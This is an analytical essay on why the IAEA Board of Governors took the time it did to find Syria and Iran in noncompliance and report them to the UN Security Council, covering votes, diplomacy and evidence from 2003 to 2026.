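ElBaradei's reluctance fits a principle he stated in November 2008, when he argued against cutting off technical aid to Syria: "people and countries are innocent until proven guilty." Acton and colleagues thought this was the wrong standard for states. Unlike a suspect in a police investigation, a state can block the IAEA's access and so prevent anyone from proving its guilt.

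The IAEA also had a habit of avoiding special inspections. In the early 1990s the Board had said that they should take place "in rare occasions only", which Heinonen thinks some people came to read as never. North Korea's refusal of one in 1993 had set off an international crisis, and the IAEA had not tried again.

Braun gives two reasons against a special inspection in the later period. If the inspection found little, special inspections, the agency's strongest tool, would lose value. If it found something incriminating, the finding might cause trouble inside Syria, in Syria's relations with the NPT system and in early peace talks with Israel.

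The fear of finding little was reasonable at the reactor site, which Syria had cleared and the inspectors had already sampled. It was less reasonable at the three locations they had never seen. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that when the IAEA took samples at those locations in 2024, one had a significant number of processed uranium particles, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide. An inspection in 2009 might well have found as much or more. The worry about political trouble would have been a better reason for governments on the Board to hold back than for the inspectors who report to them.

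A refusal would have given the Board legal grounds for an earlier finding, as it did in North Korea's case. Schulte expected the process to be slower for Syria. The Board would have to declare access "essential and urgent", then find noncompliance, then report it, with a contentious vote likely at each step. He thought this might take until the autumn of 2010, still more than half a year before the actual finding. If ElBaradei had made the demand in early 2009, when Acton and colleagues called for it, the Board could have acted that year.

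How the Board would have voted is uncertain. Schulte counted on large majorities because the Board had just censured Iran by 25 to 3, but governors were already divided over Syria in late 2008. He warned that a lack of Board support for a special inspection would damage both Amano and the wider system. But governors can judge a plain refusal more easily than a technical inference from pipes and photographs. *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* quotes Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, as saying that a refusal "would have lent much more substance to the referral". Heinonen agreed that a refusal would have made the case clearer.

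A demand in 2009 would probably have brought the finding forward by a year or more. The Board would then have found that Syria was blocking verification, leaving open whether it had built a reactor.

### What changed when Amano took over

Amano replaced ElBaradei as Director General in December 2009. A leaked cable from the US Mission to the UN in Vienna (2010) said his first report on Syria raised concerns "in stronger terms than previous DG reports" and read like a precursor to a special inspection.

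The pace did not change much under Amano. After the inspectors' visit, the case spent a little over 17 months under ElBaradei and almost 18 under Amano before the Secretariat reached its conclusion. Hibbs (2011), in *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*, says that Amano gave Syria about a year to clear the matter up. He had narrowly won election against the opposition of many developing countries, and some of them were ready to confront him. Meanwhile, he collected data to check the American intelligence. In November 2010 he wrote directly to Syria's foreign minister to ask for prompt access. Syria replied in February 2011 that it would continue to cooperate, but it did not do so on Dair Alzour.

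The new Director General, Amano, mattered more for how the investigation ended. He was willing to give the Board his "best assessment" without access or certainty. ElBaradei's remark about innocence suggests he would have been slower to do so, but the comparison is not quite fair because he left office before the corroborating work was finished.

### Seventeen votes to six

The Board adopted its resolution on 9 June 2011 by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against. The 17 supporters were fewer than half of the Board's members but a clear majority of the votes cast for or against.

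The IAEA Board based its finding of noncompliance narrowly on Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" and failure to provide design information, which it found breached Articles 41 and 42 of Syria's safeguards agreement. The resolution mentions Syria's three years of obstruction only in its preamble, so the Board did not rely on the easier argument that the agency could not verify Syria's declarations. The Board also stated as fact what the Secretariat had called very likely, which made the finding easier to criticize.

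Diplomats from countries that abstained told Crail that "very likely" was not definitive, and one called the legal basis "fragile". They did not directly dispute the technical findings, but they disliked the agency's reliance on other governments' intelligence. In its report, the Secretariat had already responded to the demand for proof by arguing that safeguards conclusions always rest on reasonable inference. Fitzpatrick, a former American official and co-author of the 2009 appeal, thought the IAEA had set an important precedent by drawing a conclusion despite Syria's refusal to cooperate. Pellaud called the approach a new tool, though a weaker one than a clear determination of noncompliance.

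Russia objected on different grounds, stating that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". This is a serious argument against sending the case to the Security Council, which deals with threats to peace, but it has little bearing on whether Syria broke its agreement. Syria had a duty to declare the reactor as soon as it decided to build it, and the bombing of the reactor did not cancel the breach. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, called the secret construction "one of the most serious safeguards violations possible". Supporters also argued that the credibility of safeguards was at stake after years of defiance.

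Hibbs reports that the United States considered a resolution that would find Syria in noncompliance without immediately reporting it to the Security Council. It dropped the idea when it learned that only one more country would switch from abstaining to supporting the resolution.

The timing made governors more wary. Syria was violently suppressing protests, NATO was intervening in Libya, and European governments had circulated a draft Council resolution on Syrian human rights abuses the day before. An ambassador from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, told Hibbs that the nuclear resolution was "meant to further the goal of regime change". A senior Western official denied any direct link.

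The Security Council took no action over the reactor. Hibbs and Braun had both expected this, because Russia and China could veto any resolution. The Board had referred the case to the Council without delay, but an earlier finding would have faced the same possible vetoes.

### After Assad: the fuel behind the walls

Syria's position changed only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the IAEA unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency about a previously undeclared site that held nuclear material.

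Grossi and his inspectors visited in August. They had to "tear down walls" to reach the hidden material, he said in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them as fuel rods. They also saw large stores of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). At Dair Alzour itself, excavators had uncovered cooling infrastructure that matched a reactor's.

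On 1 September the IAEA reported that it could now establish that Syria's former authorities had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) adds that Syria had since supplied the missing accounts and design information. Grossi told reporters on 7 September that the reactor had been "almost completed" and was of a type very efficient at producing weapons material, but he would not judge the former government's intentions.

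Two days later, the Board unanimously closed the case, 19 years and three days after the air strike. It terminated the provisions of its 2011 resolution and commended Syria for resolving its noncompliance, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past* (2026) reports. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia sponsored the text; Jordan had abstained in 2011.

In 2011 the Secretariat correctly identified the building from images, particles and plumbing, without the access it kept asking for. It had checked the intelligence against its own samples and observations. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, nevertheless repeated that conclusions should not rest solely on third-party information, satellite imagery and uncorroborated inference. That is a fair general caution, and one correct inference does not show that the next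 one will be correct, but the Syria finding did not rest solely on such evidence.

If the Board had insisted on certainty in 2011, it would have waited another 15 years, until a war removed the government that was withholding the proof. A government that controls the evidence can prevent the Board from reaching certainty for as long as that government stays in power.

The noncompliance finding did not substitute for access. In 2011 the Secretariat could say nothing about the three other locations, and neither its report nor the Board's resolution mentioned a stock of reactor fuel. The 73 tonnes of uranium stayed outside safeguards throughout Syria's civil war.

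## Deciding on the evidence: why the Board took two years over Iran

The Board could have found Iran in noncompliance on 26 November 2003, when it adopted a resolution on Iran 16 days after the Secretariat finished its full report. In Syria's case, the Board later also took 16 days from report to finding. But the 2003 resolution on Iran only deplored its conduct, and the Board took another 668 days to find Iran in noncompliance, based on the same facts.

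### What the Board knew in November 2003

The IAEA's report of 10 November 2003 left little doubt that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Iran had by then admitted that it had been developing centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, for 18 years, and laser enrichment for 12. Paragraph 48 listed the failures the Secretariat had discovered since its August report. Iran had tested centrifuges with imported uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, in 1999 and 2002, and had reported neither the tests nor the enriched uranium they produced. It had also enriched uranium metal with lasers, and had irradiated uranium in a research reactor and separated a little plutonium from it. It had withheld design information about the sites of this work and had obstructed inspectors "through concealment".

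Most of the breaches involved small amounts of material, as the Secretariat acknowledged. But they concerned enrichment and reprocessing, the two activities that can produce material for a bomb.

The list of breaches had hardly grown by the time the Board cited this report in its finding, printed in IAEA (2005). In its report of 2 September 2005, the IAEA mentioned one later lapse, Iran's late notice of some tunnelling at its uranium conversion plant in Esfahan, and stated that it had identified no additional failures. Iran had also corrected much of what it had done wrong. By November 2004 it had handed over the missing accounts and design information, and the Secretariat was ready to treat the conversion and laser work as routine matters. The grounds for a finding were therefore at least as good in 2003 as in 2005.

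### June to November 2003: a deadline that Iran met

The Board first discussed a written report on Iran on 18 and 19 June 2003. It passed no resolution, but the chair issued a statement that expressed concern about Iran's failures and encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into its pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran fed gas into the first centrifuge there on 25 June.

In a resolution on 12 September, the Board decided that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to remedy its failures and cooperate fully by the end of October. The Board had used the same wording with North Korea in 1993.

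Unlike North Korea, Iran agreed to the demands. On 16 October Hassan Rouhani, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council and later its president, told ElBaradei in Tehran that Iran would disclose all its nuclear activities. Most of Iran's admissions came in a letter on 21 October. In November the Board noted ElBaradei's statement that Iran had taken the actions the September resolution demanded.

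Iran's confession gave the Board the evidence for a finding. It also gave governors who preferred to wait a good argument, since they could now say that the pressure was working and that a finding might end Iran's cooperation.

### The bargain with France, Germany and Britain

On the day of Iran's letter, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain issued an agreed statement with Rouhani in Tehran. In it, Iran announced that it had decided voluntarily to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing. The suspension took effect on 10 November, the date of the Secretariat's report.

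In return, Iran wanted its case to stay out of the Security Council. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. According to Findlay, the three European governments preferred that the Board not find Iran in noncompliance while they were seeking a settlement. In the letter of 21 October, Iran asked the IAEA to consider, when writing its report, Iran's fears that full disclosure would lead to more sanctions. President Mohammad Khatami said more bluntly on 12 November that Iran's future cooperation depended on the outcome of the coming Board meeting, according to Dawn's *Iran has complaints over IAEA report* (2003).

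A draft of the November resolution nearly put the bargain in writing. Iran Watch's *Proposal for a Resolution on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* provided that the Board itself should deal with Iran's past failures "as long as the active cooperation of Iran continues". The Board dropped that clause before adopting the resolution.

In the text it adopted, the IAEA Board welcomed Iran's "active cooperation and openness," strongly deplored its past breaches, and warned that it would meet immediately to consider all its options if "any further serious Iranian failures" came to light. The breaches it already knew of were enough for a finding of noncompliance, but the Board made its next step depend on what Iran did or revealed later.

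### "Breach" instead of "non-compliance"

ElBaradei's choice of words made it easier for the Board to hold back. Findlay recounts that in 2003 the George W. Bush administration pressed the Secretariat to use the term "non-compliance" because it believed the Statute would then require the Board to send the case to the Security Council. The Europeans wanted to avoid a referral. ElBaradei consulted the IAEA's lawyers, who examined the Statute, the safeguards agreements and the earlier cases. They concluded that he could decide whether and when to report noncompliance and whether to use the word, and that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" all meant the same. ElBaradei wrote of "breaches" in his report, and the Board repeated the term in its resolution.

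The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If a breach is the same as noncompliance, ElBaradei did report noncompliance on 10 November 2003, and the Board had what it needed under Article XII.C. Avoiding the word "noncompliance" could then have made only a political difference, by preventing the United States from arguing that the head of the agency had already settled the matter.

That difference probably added little to the delay on its own. The Board found Libya in noncompliance even though the report on Libya had also avoided the word, and only three days later it adopted a resolution on Iran without a finding. When the Board did find Iran in noncompliance in 2005, the Secretariat still hadn't used the term.

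ElBaradei also wrote in the November 2003 report that there was so far "no evidence" that the undeclared work was related to a nuclear weapons programme, and this may have mattered more. He added that, because Iran had concealed so much, it would take time to conclude that the programme was entirely peaceful. According to VOA's *IAEA Studies Confidential Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2003), the United States criticised the report, and the agency replied that it had serious concerns but could not draw firm conclusions before the Board met. The Board could find Iran in noncompliance without evidence of a weapons programme, but governors who wanted more time could point to ElBaradei's uncertainty.

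### Seven more meetings without a finding

Between November 2003 and September 2005, the Board took up Iran's case at seven more meetings. It adopted five resolutions and twice left the chair to sum up the discussion.

| Outcome | What had happened since the last meeting | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2004 | It emerged that Iran had left its drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, out of the October declaration | Put off its response to the omission until June |
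| 18 June 2004 | The Secretariat issued another report | Deplored the quality of Iran's cooperation |
| 18 September 2004 | Iran broke seals on centrifuge equipment and began a large test of its conversion plant | Put off a decision on further steps until November |
| 29 November 2004 | Iran agreed with the Europeans in Paris to suspend enrichment work again | Called the suspension essential, though voluntary |
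| March 2005 | The head of safeguards gave an oral update | Left the conclusions to the chair |
| June 2005 | The head of safeguards gave another oral update | Left the conclusions to the chair |
| 11 August 2005 | Iran restarted uranium conversion | Urged Iran to stop and asked for a full report by 3 September |

The P-2 drawings were the first test of the Board's warning. In October 2003 Iran had promised a full picture of its nuclear activities, and in November the Board had called it essential that this picture be complete. Within four months the Board knew it was incomplete. Arguably the omission was not a new breach of the safeguards agreement, which mainly covers nuclear material and the places that handle it. But it was the kind of discovery the warning seemed to be about, and the Board waited for its next meeting.

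In June 2004 Iran announced that it would again produce centrifuges, and it broke IAEA seals on the equipment, as Anna Langenbach of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts in a brief on the case. It also said it would resume producing uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and in August it began a test at Esfahan with 37 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate. The first bargain had collapsed, but the Board still did not find Iran in noncompliance.

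The three European governments negotiated a second one instead. Under the Paris agreement of November 2004, Iran again suspended its enrichment work for as long as the talks lasted. According to Paul Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the suspension covered making, importing, assembling, testing and operating centrifuges. The Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful and hoped that Iran would eventually give up enrichment. Iran maintained that the NPT gave it a right to enrich. The agreement didn't settle that dispute, but it kept the suspension in place for almost nine months, and the Board passed no resolution at either of its regular meetings in that period.

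### Iran's changing answers

Iran's habit of disclosing things in pieces gave the Board a reason to keep asking for reports. The Secretariat's account of Iran's centrifuge programme, among the papers that Kofi Annan (2006), in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*, forwarded to the Security Council, traces several versions of the story:

- In February 2003 Iran said that it had begun the work only in 1997, using public information and computer simulations, and had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material. The IAEA's experts concluded that Iran could not have got so far that way.
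- In August it said that it had decided on the programme in 1985 and had obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.
- In October it admitted the tests with uranium gas. They had used up 1.9 kilograms of gas, which Iran had earlier claimed to have lost through leaking valves.

The pattern continued after the November 2003 report. Iran had said its plutonium experiments ended in 1993, but the samples appeared to be younger. In April 2005 it said it had purified some of the plutonium in 1995 and 1998. In January 2005 it showed inspectors a single handwritten page about the 1987 offer of centrifuge technology and said no other record of the offer existed. In August 2005 inspectors were checking the stamps in an Iranian official's passport to work out when he had met the suppliers.

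Some of the delay in the investigation was not Iran's fault. To find out where traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran had come from, the IAEA needed centrifuge parts from another country, and it received them only on 21 May 2005. The laboratory finished its analysis in early August. On balance, the results supported Iran's explanation that most of the traces had arrived on imported equipment.

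These inquiries concerned whether Iran was hiding anything else. Their results could not change the fact that it had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring either. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in noncompliance even though it noted that important issues remained unclear "after two and a half years of intensive inspections and investigation". It could have made the same finding in 2003, when the breaches were just as clear, although more questions were open.

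### Opposition, consensus and the shadow of Iraq

Much of the Board would have resisted a finding of noncompliance in 2003 or 2004. In 2005, 15 of the 35 governors represented members of the Non-Aligned Movement, to which Iran also belongs. At earlier meetings, these states had been more sympathetic to Iran than Western governments were. Russia and China held that the IAEA could resolve the case without the Security Council.

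This opposition was powerful mainly because the supporters of a finding wanted consensus. By Langenbach's count, the Board had voted only twice in two decades. As long as the supporters kept to that custom, a sizeable minority could block a finding by declining to agree.

The war in Iraq probably made governors more cautious too. ElBaradei first briefed the Board on Iran on 17 March 2003, three days before the American-led invasion began. Governors who had just watched the United States go to war over alleged weapons programmes had cause to worry about what it might do with a formal finding against Iraq's neighbour. The United States was campaigning for the word "non-compliance" with the stated purpose of securing a referral, which must have added to that worry.

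There is little documentary evidence for this motive, though. None of the Board's resolutions on Iran from November 2003 to September 2005 gives it as a reason, and diplomats seldom put such fears on the record. Langenbach wrote after the 2005 vote that another military campaign in the Middle East would be politically disastrous, but she thought the Security Council was very unlikely to authorise force and unlikely even to impose economic sanctions. The fear was also more about the Council than about the finding itself. Governors who held it could have accepted a finding earlier if its sponsors had been willing to leave the Council out, and most of the doubters did let one that did so pass in September 2005.

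### August 2005: Iran restarts conversion

In May 2005 the Europeans promised Iran a proposal for a long-term settlement by the end of July or early August. On 1 August, four days before the proposal arrived, Iran notified the IAEA that it would resume converting ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride at Esfahan. It complained of "prolonged and fruitless negotiations".

The three governments answered the next day that they would end the talks and "pursue other courses of action" if Iran went ahead. Iran began feeding ore concentrate into the plant on 8 August and removed the remaining IAEA seals on 10 August. On 11 August the Board, already in session, called on Iran to restore the suspension. Iran refused, and on 24 September, 54 days after its notice, the Board found it in noncompliance.

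Restarting the plant did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant in 2000, announced the restart in advance and left the product under the agency's surveillance. The Board had described the suspension as a "voluntary, non legally binding confidence building measure". Iran also disputed that it had broken the Paris agreement, arguing that the IAEA had not originally counted conversion as an enrichment-related activity.

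The restart therefore gave the Board no legal basis for a finding of noncompliance, even though it had prompted the finding. The Board deplored the restart in the preamble but had to base the finding on the breaches described in the 2003 report.

Iran had done much the same in the summer of 2004 without this result. The most likely explanation is that the Europeans still had something left to try in 2004. By August 2005 they had made two agreements with Iran, both had failed, and Iran had resumed work before reading their offer. They had also publicly threatened to take action, so another round of talks on the old terms would have damaged their credibility.

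### A finding without a report to the Council

The Board adopted the resolution by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against it, and Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained. India voted in favour, although Iran had counted on its support.

The first draft would also have reported Iran to the Security Council. The Europeans, the main drafters, took that out because several governments, above all Russia and China, wanted more time for diplomacy. The Board said only, in the final text, that it would address the "timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C". It thus accepted that it had to report Iran but did not say when it would. An American official told Arms Control Today that the Europeans had tried to make the Board's November meeting the deadline, but they did not succeed.

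The concession persuaded Russia and China to abstain rather than vote against the resolution, which left Venezuela as the only country to oppose it. Their abstentions mattered to the sponsors because both countries had a veto in the Security Council, where the case would have to go next. The Board could lawfully have referred the case in September over their objections, but the referral would probably have achieved nothing.

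Separating the finding from the referral also weakened the argument that had delayed the finding for two years. If the Board could find noncompliance without immediately referring the case to the Council, it could have done so in November 2003. The United States would have objected to the separation, since it wanted the finding as a way to get the referral. Iran would presumably have objected to the finding, which would have left Iran under threat of referral during the talks. The Europeans might have seen that threat as useful, but they chose not to risk the agreement they had just made.

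### Iran's case that the process was political

Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, called the resolution "illegal, illogical and politically motivated". The Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA had set out Iran's reasons 12 days before the vote, in *Iranian Nuclear Policy & Activities* (2005). The Mission argued that a few Western governments had turned a technical matter into a political dispute, and that the Board treated Iran worse than other states. It pointed to the small quantities of material involved, including about 200 milligrams of plutonium, and to Iran's cooperation, which it put at more than 1,300 person-days of inspections.

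Iran was right that it had not been obliged to tell the IAEA earlier about Natanz, the site that had made the case famous. Its arrangements with the agency at the time required it to provide design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The British governor had acknowledged in March 2003 that Iran would have had to give earlier notice only if it had already accepted the agency's newer rules. The Secretariat left the construction of Natanz off its lists of Iran's failures.

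The same defence does not work for the Kalaye Electric workshop or the laser laboratories, because Iran had already used nuclear material there. The mission's claim that "concealment" was an incorrect term is also unconvincing. Khatami had defended the concealment in November 2003 as a response to American efforts to stop Iran's programme and impose sanctions, which amounts to admitting it.

The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. The Board adopted its sixth resolution on Iran three days after closing the South Korean case without adopting any. Iran's programme was much larger and its deception had lasted much longer, so different treatment was defensible. But the Board had no written standard it could use to show that it was applying the same test to both countries.

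Politics clearly determined when the Board acted. For almost two years this worked in Iran's favour, because the Board withheld a finding that the evidence supported.

### Which of the causes would have been enough

Most of the obstacles to a finding of noncompliance were still there on 24 September 2005. American troops were still in Iraq, ElBaradei had not changed his wording, and Iran had not answered all the inspectors' questions. Russia, China and many non-aligned governments still opposed referring the case to the UN Security Council. The Board set aside its custom of consensus and made the finding by a vote, which suggests that neither the custom nor the other obstacles would have prevented a finding if the Europeans had pushed for one earlier.

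France, Germany and Britain had changed their position. Eleven of the 22 votes in favour came from members of the European Union. If those eleven had abstained, the resolution would still have passed by 11 votes to 1, but with the support of fewer than a third of the Board's members. The United States had wanted a finding since 2003, but it could hardly have used one that its main allies refused to support.

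The European bargain is therefore the best single explanation for the delay between November 2003 and August 2005. It doesn't explain the meetings of June and September 2003, which came before the Tehran statement and the full report. The bargain also depended on some of the other causes. Iran would have had little reason to suspend enrichment in exchange for not being referred to the Security Council if referral had posed no threat, and American conduct in Iraq had made that threat believable. The Board's custom of deciding by consensus then made the bargain easy to keep, because the Europeans only had to avoid proposing a finding, rather than vote against one at each meeting.

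It is harder to say what would have happened if the Europeans had asked for a finding in November 2003. The Board's membership was somewhat different then, Iran had just begun to cooperate, and the invasion of Iraq had begun only eight months earlier. The Europeans might have won a vote by a smaller margin than in 2005, or they might have decided not to risk one.

### Another 133 days to the Security Council

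After the finding, Iran threatened to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in December 2003 but never ratified, and to leave the NPT if the Board reported it to the Council. By 19 October it had banned imports from several countries that had voted for the resolution. It also made concessions, giving inspectors more documents, letting them interview officials they had previously been unable to meet, and on 1 November admitting them to buildings at the Parchin military site.

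The Board met again in November 2005 and did not report Iran. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) says that the Board held off in both September and November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy. Kerr describes a second purpose for the delay. Russia was offering Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian soil, and the United States and the Europeans supported the offer largely to win Russian and Chinese votes for a referral if the offer failed.

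On 3 January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume research on centrifuges. It removed the IAEA's seals at Natanz and two other sites on 10 and 11 January. On 12 January the Europeans declared that the talks had reached an impasse and said they would call for a special meeting of the Board. On 30 January the foreign ministers of Russia and China agreed to support a report to the Council, on the condition that the Council not act until after the Board's March meeting.

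By then the Secretariat had also found more troubling evidence. Its update of 31 January described alleged studies of high explosives and a missile warhead, as well as a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape related to weapon components. But the Secretariat had already told the Board about the casting document in its report of 18 November, and the Board had not reported Iran at its meeting that month. As in August, Iran's decision to restart suspended work seems to have moved governments more than anything the inspectors found.

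On 4 February 2006, 32 days after Iran's announcement, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions. The country list in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) shows why the majority was larger than in September. Seventeen states that had supported the September finding voted in favour again, joined by five that had abstained (Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen) and five new Board members. Cuba, Venezuela and Syria, which was then secretly building its own reactor at Dair Alzour, voted against.

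ElBaradei wrote to the Security Council the same day and enclosed the Board's resolutions and the Secretariat's reports going back to March 2003. A day after the vote, Iran carried out its main threat and stopped following the Additional Protocol. On 11 February it began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge. By 12 February the IAEA had removed, at Iran's request, the seals and cameras that the safeguards agreement did not require.

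## Reporting to the Security Council: Iran from 2019 to 2026

The Board found Iran in noncompliance for the second time on 12 June 2025 and reported the finding to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days later. It had reported its first finding in less than a third of that time. The second finding came only 12 days after the Secretariat's full report, but inspectors had been asking Iran the underlying questions since 2019.

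After the first report, in 2006, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on Iran. It suspended them under a nuclear deal that Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany and Britain. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran and the remaining parties were still arguing over it when the second case came to a vote.

### Six years of unanswered questions

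The case began with traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which sponsored the 2025 resolution, summarised the Secretariat's conclusions in a joint speech, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2025). Iran had refused to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations that were part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. It had also kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at a site called Turquzabad until 2018, and the IAEA did not know where the material or equipment had gone. Iran had cleaned up the locations despite being asked by the IAEA to preserve them, in some cases demolishing whole buildings.

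This obstruction explains part of the six years, but the Board was involved for most of that time. From June 2020 it passed several resolutions urging Iran to cooperate, none of which found it in noncompliance. In one, adopted by 26 votes to 2, the Board said it was "essential and urgent" that Iran act without delay, according to Crisis Group. In 1993 the Board had made the same demand of North Korea and found it in noncompliance within weeks, but with Iran it passed more resolutions.

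The 2025 finding was easy to delay because it rested on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time. The secret uranium enrichment that Iran admitted to in 2003 had happened on particular dates, but no particular day turns a slow answer into a refusal. Each further month of silence also made the case a little stronger, so a governor could always argue for waiting another quarter.

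The Board broke this pattern in November 2024 by asking for a comprehensive report, which gave governments something definite to vote on. The report arrived on 31 May 2025 and brought together disputes that most governors had followed for years. The Board made its finding 12 days later, but it had been deliberating for about five years, counting from the first resolution in June 2020. The sponsors acknowledged a year after the finding that "we deliberated for years", in a statement to the Board published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Much of the time that seems to have been spent gathering evidence was therefore spent deciding.

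Two other things made a quick vote possible. The sponsors did not wait for consensus, and won by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. They also postponed the report to the Security Council, as the Europeans had done in 2005, so governors who feared that step did not have to take it yet.

### Nuclear talks and an October deadline

The United States was negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme when the Board met in June 2025. The sponsors acknowledged in their speech that other governments were asking how a finding of noncompliance would affect the talks. They said it would strengthen diplomacy, because any lasting agreement needed Iran's full cooperation with inspectors, and that Iran's legal obligations could not depend on "separate political considerations". But they deferred the report to the Security Council for a political reason, to give Iran a "final opportunity".

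The power to restore the old UN sanctions on Iran was also due to expire on 18 October 2025. Under this procedure, usually called snapback, a member of the 2015 deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France or the United States could veto such a vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

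The Europeans had to start the procedure by about 18 September for the 30 days to run out before then. The Board's next regular meeting after June was in the second week of September, so the June meeting was the last regular one at which the Board could make a finding comfortably before the decision on sanctions. A finding in June could help the Europeans justify that decision.

The deadline's influence on the timing is inferred from the dates. The sponsors did not mention the deadline in their speech, and they did not legally need a finding to trigger snapback, which depended on Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal, not of its safeguards agreement. Even without a deadline, the Secretariat's report would have led to a vote in June. The deadline probably made the sponsors less willing to wait until autumn, but it is hard to say by how much.

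The three European governments started the procedure in late August. The Council then voted 9 to 4, with 2 abstentions, against a draft resolution that would have extended the sanctions relief to April 2026, according to the UN. The sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. That was 30 days after the European request and 108 days after the Board's finding.

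### The strikes of 13 June

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and the United States joined in. The campaign lasted 12 days.

In the *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's Foreign Ministry, the three governments said that the finding "paved the way for attacks" and so became the root cause of the later trouble with inspections. They added that the Director General's reports explicitly recognised this.

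The timing is the main evidence that the finding and the attack were connected, but it is weak evidence that the finding caused the attack. A campaign of this size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so Israel must have planned it before the Board voted. Israel may have chosen the date with the vote in mind, or expected less criticism once the Board had condemned Iran. The sponsors accept that safety concerns after the strikes disrupted inspections, but that does not show whether the finding led to the strikes.

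The sequence may still affect how governors vote. During the first Iran case, some had reason to fear that the United States would use a formal finding to justify a war. In 2025 the bombing started within a day of the Board's finding. Whether or not the finding led to the bombing, governors who are asked to support another one will have a recent example of what may follow, and the Board cannot control what individual states do with its conclusions.

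### Losing sight of the uranium

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, under a law its parliament passed that came into force on 2 July 2025 (EU, 2025). Its stated reasons were safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

The most serious loss concerned Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Much of the material probably survived, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), but Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to it.

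Iran kept some contact with the IAEA. On 9 September 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed with the agency on an arrangement for restarting cooperation. Iran said it would suspend the arrangement when the UN sanctions returned, and cancelled it after the Board passed another critical resolution on 20 November, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports. Iran occasionally let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones.

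### Five meetings without a report

The Board had promised in June 2025 to deal with the "timing and content" of its report to the Security Council, a phrase it had also used in September 2005.

| Meeting | What the Board did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Found Iran in noncompliance and deferred the report | Iran and the United States were holding nuclear talks |
| September 2025 | Deferred the report again | Iran had just agreed to restart cooperation, and snapback was under way |
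| November 2025 | Asked Grossi to report on the restored UN resolutions (19 to 3, 12 abstentions) | Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| March 2026 | Deferred the report again | A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel had just begun |
| June 2026 | Demanded information and access (21 to 3, 10 abstentions) | Peace talks had stalled, and American strikes hit Iran that day |
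| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Council (23 to 3, 8 abstentions) | A 60-day period for negotiating a nuclear deal had ended in August |

The sponsors recounted this history themselves in a speech in September 2026. They called reporting a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute, then listed the meetings at which the Board had put it off, each time to give Iran a chance to change course. The UK government published the speech under the same title as the sponsors' speeches of June 2025 and June 2026.

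Both parts of that account can be true because the obligation has no deadline. A finding does not lead to sanctions or even a report to the Security Council until the Board votes again, so the states that control the votes can hold the report back as a threat for as long as that seems useful. The resolution again put off the report, and in June 2026 a senior Western diplomat described it as meant to keep up "diplomatic pressure", Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

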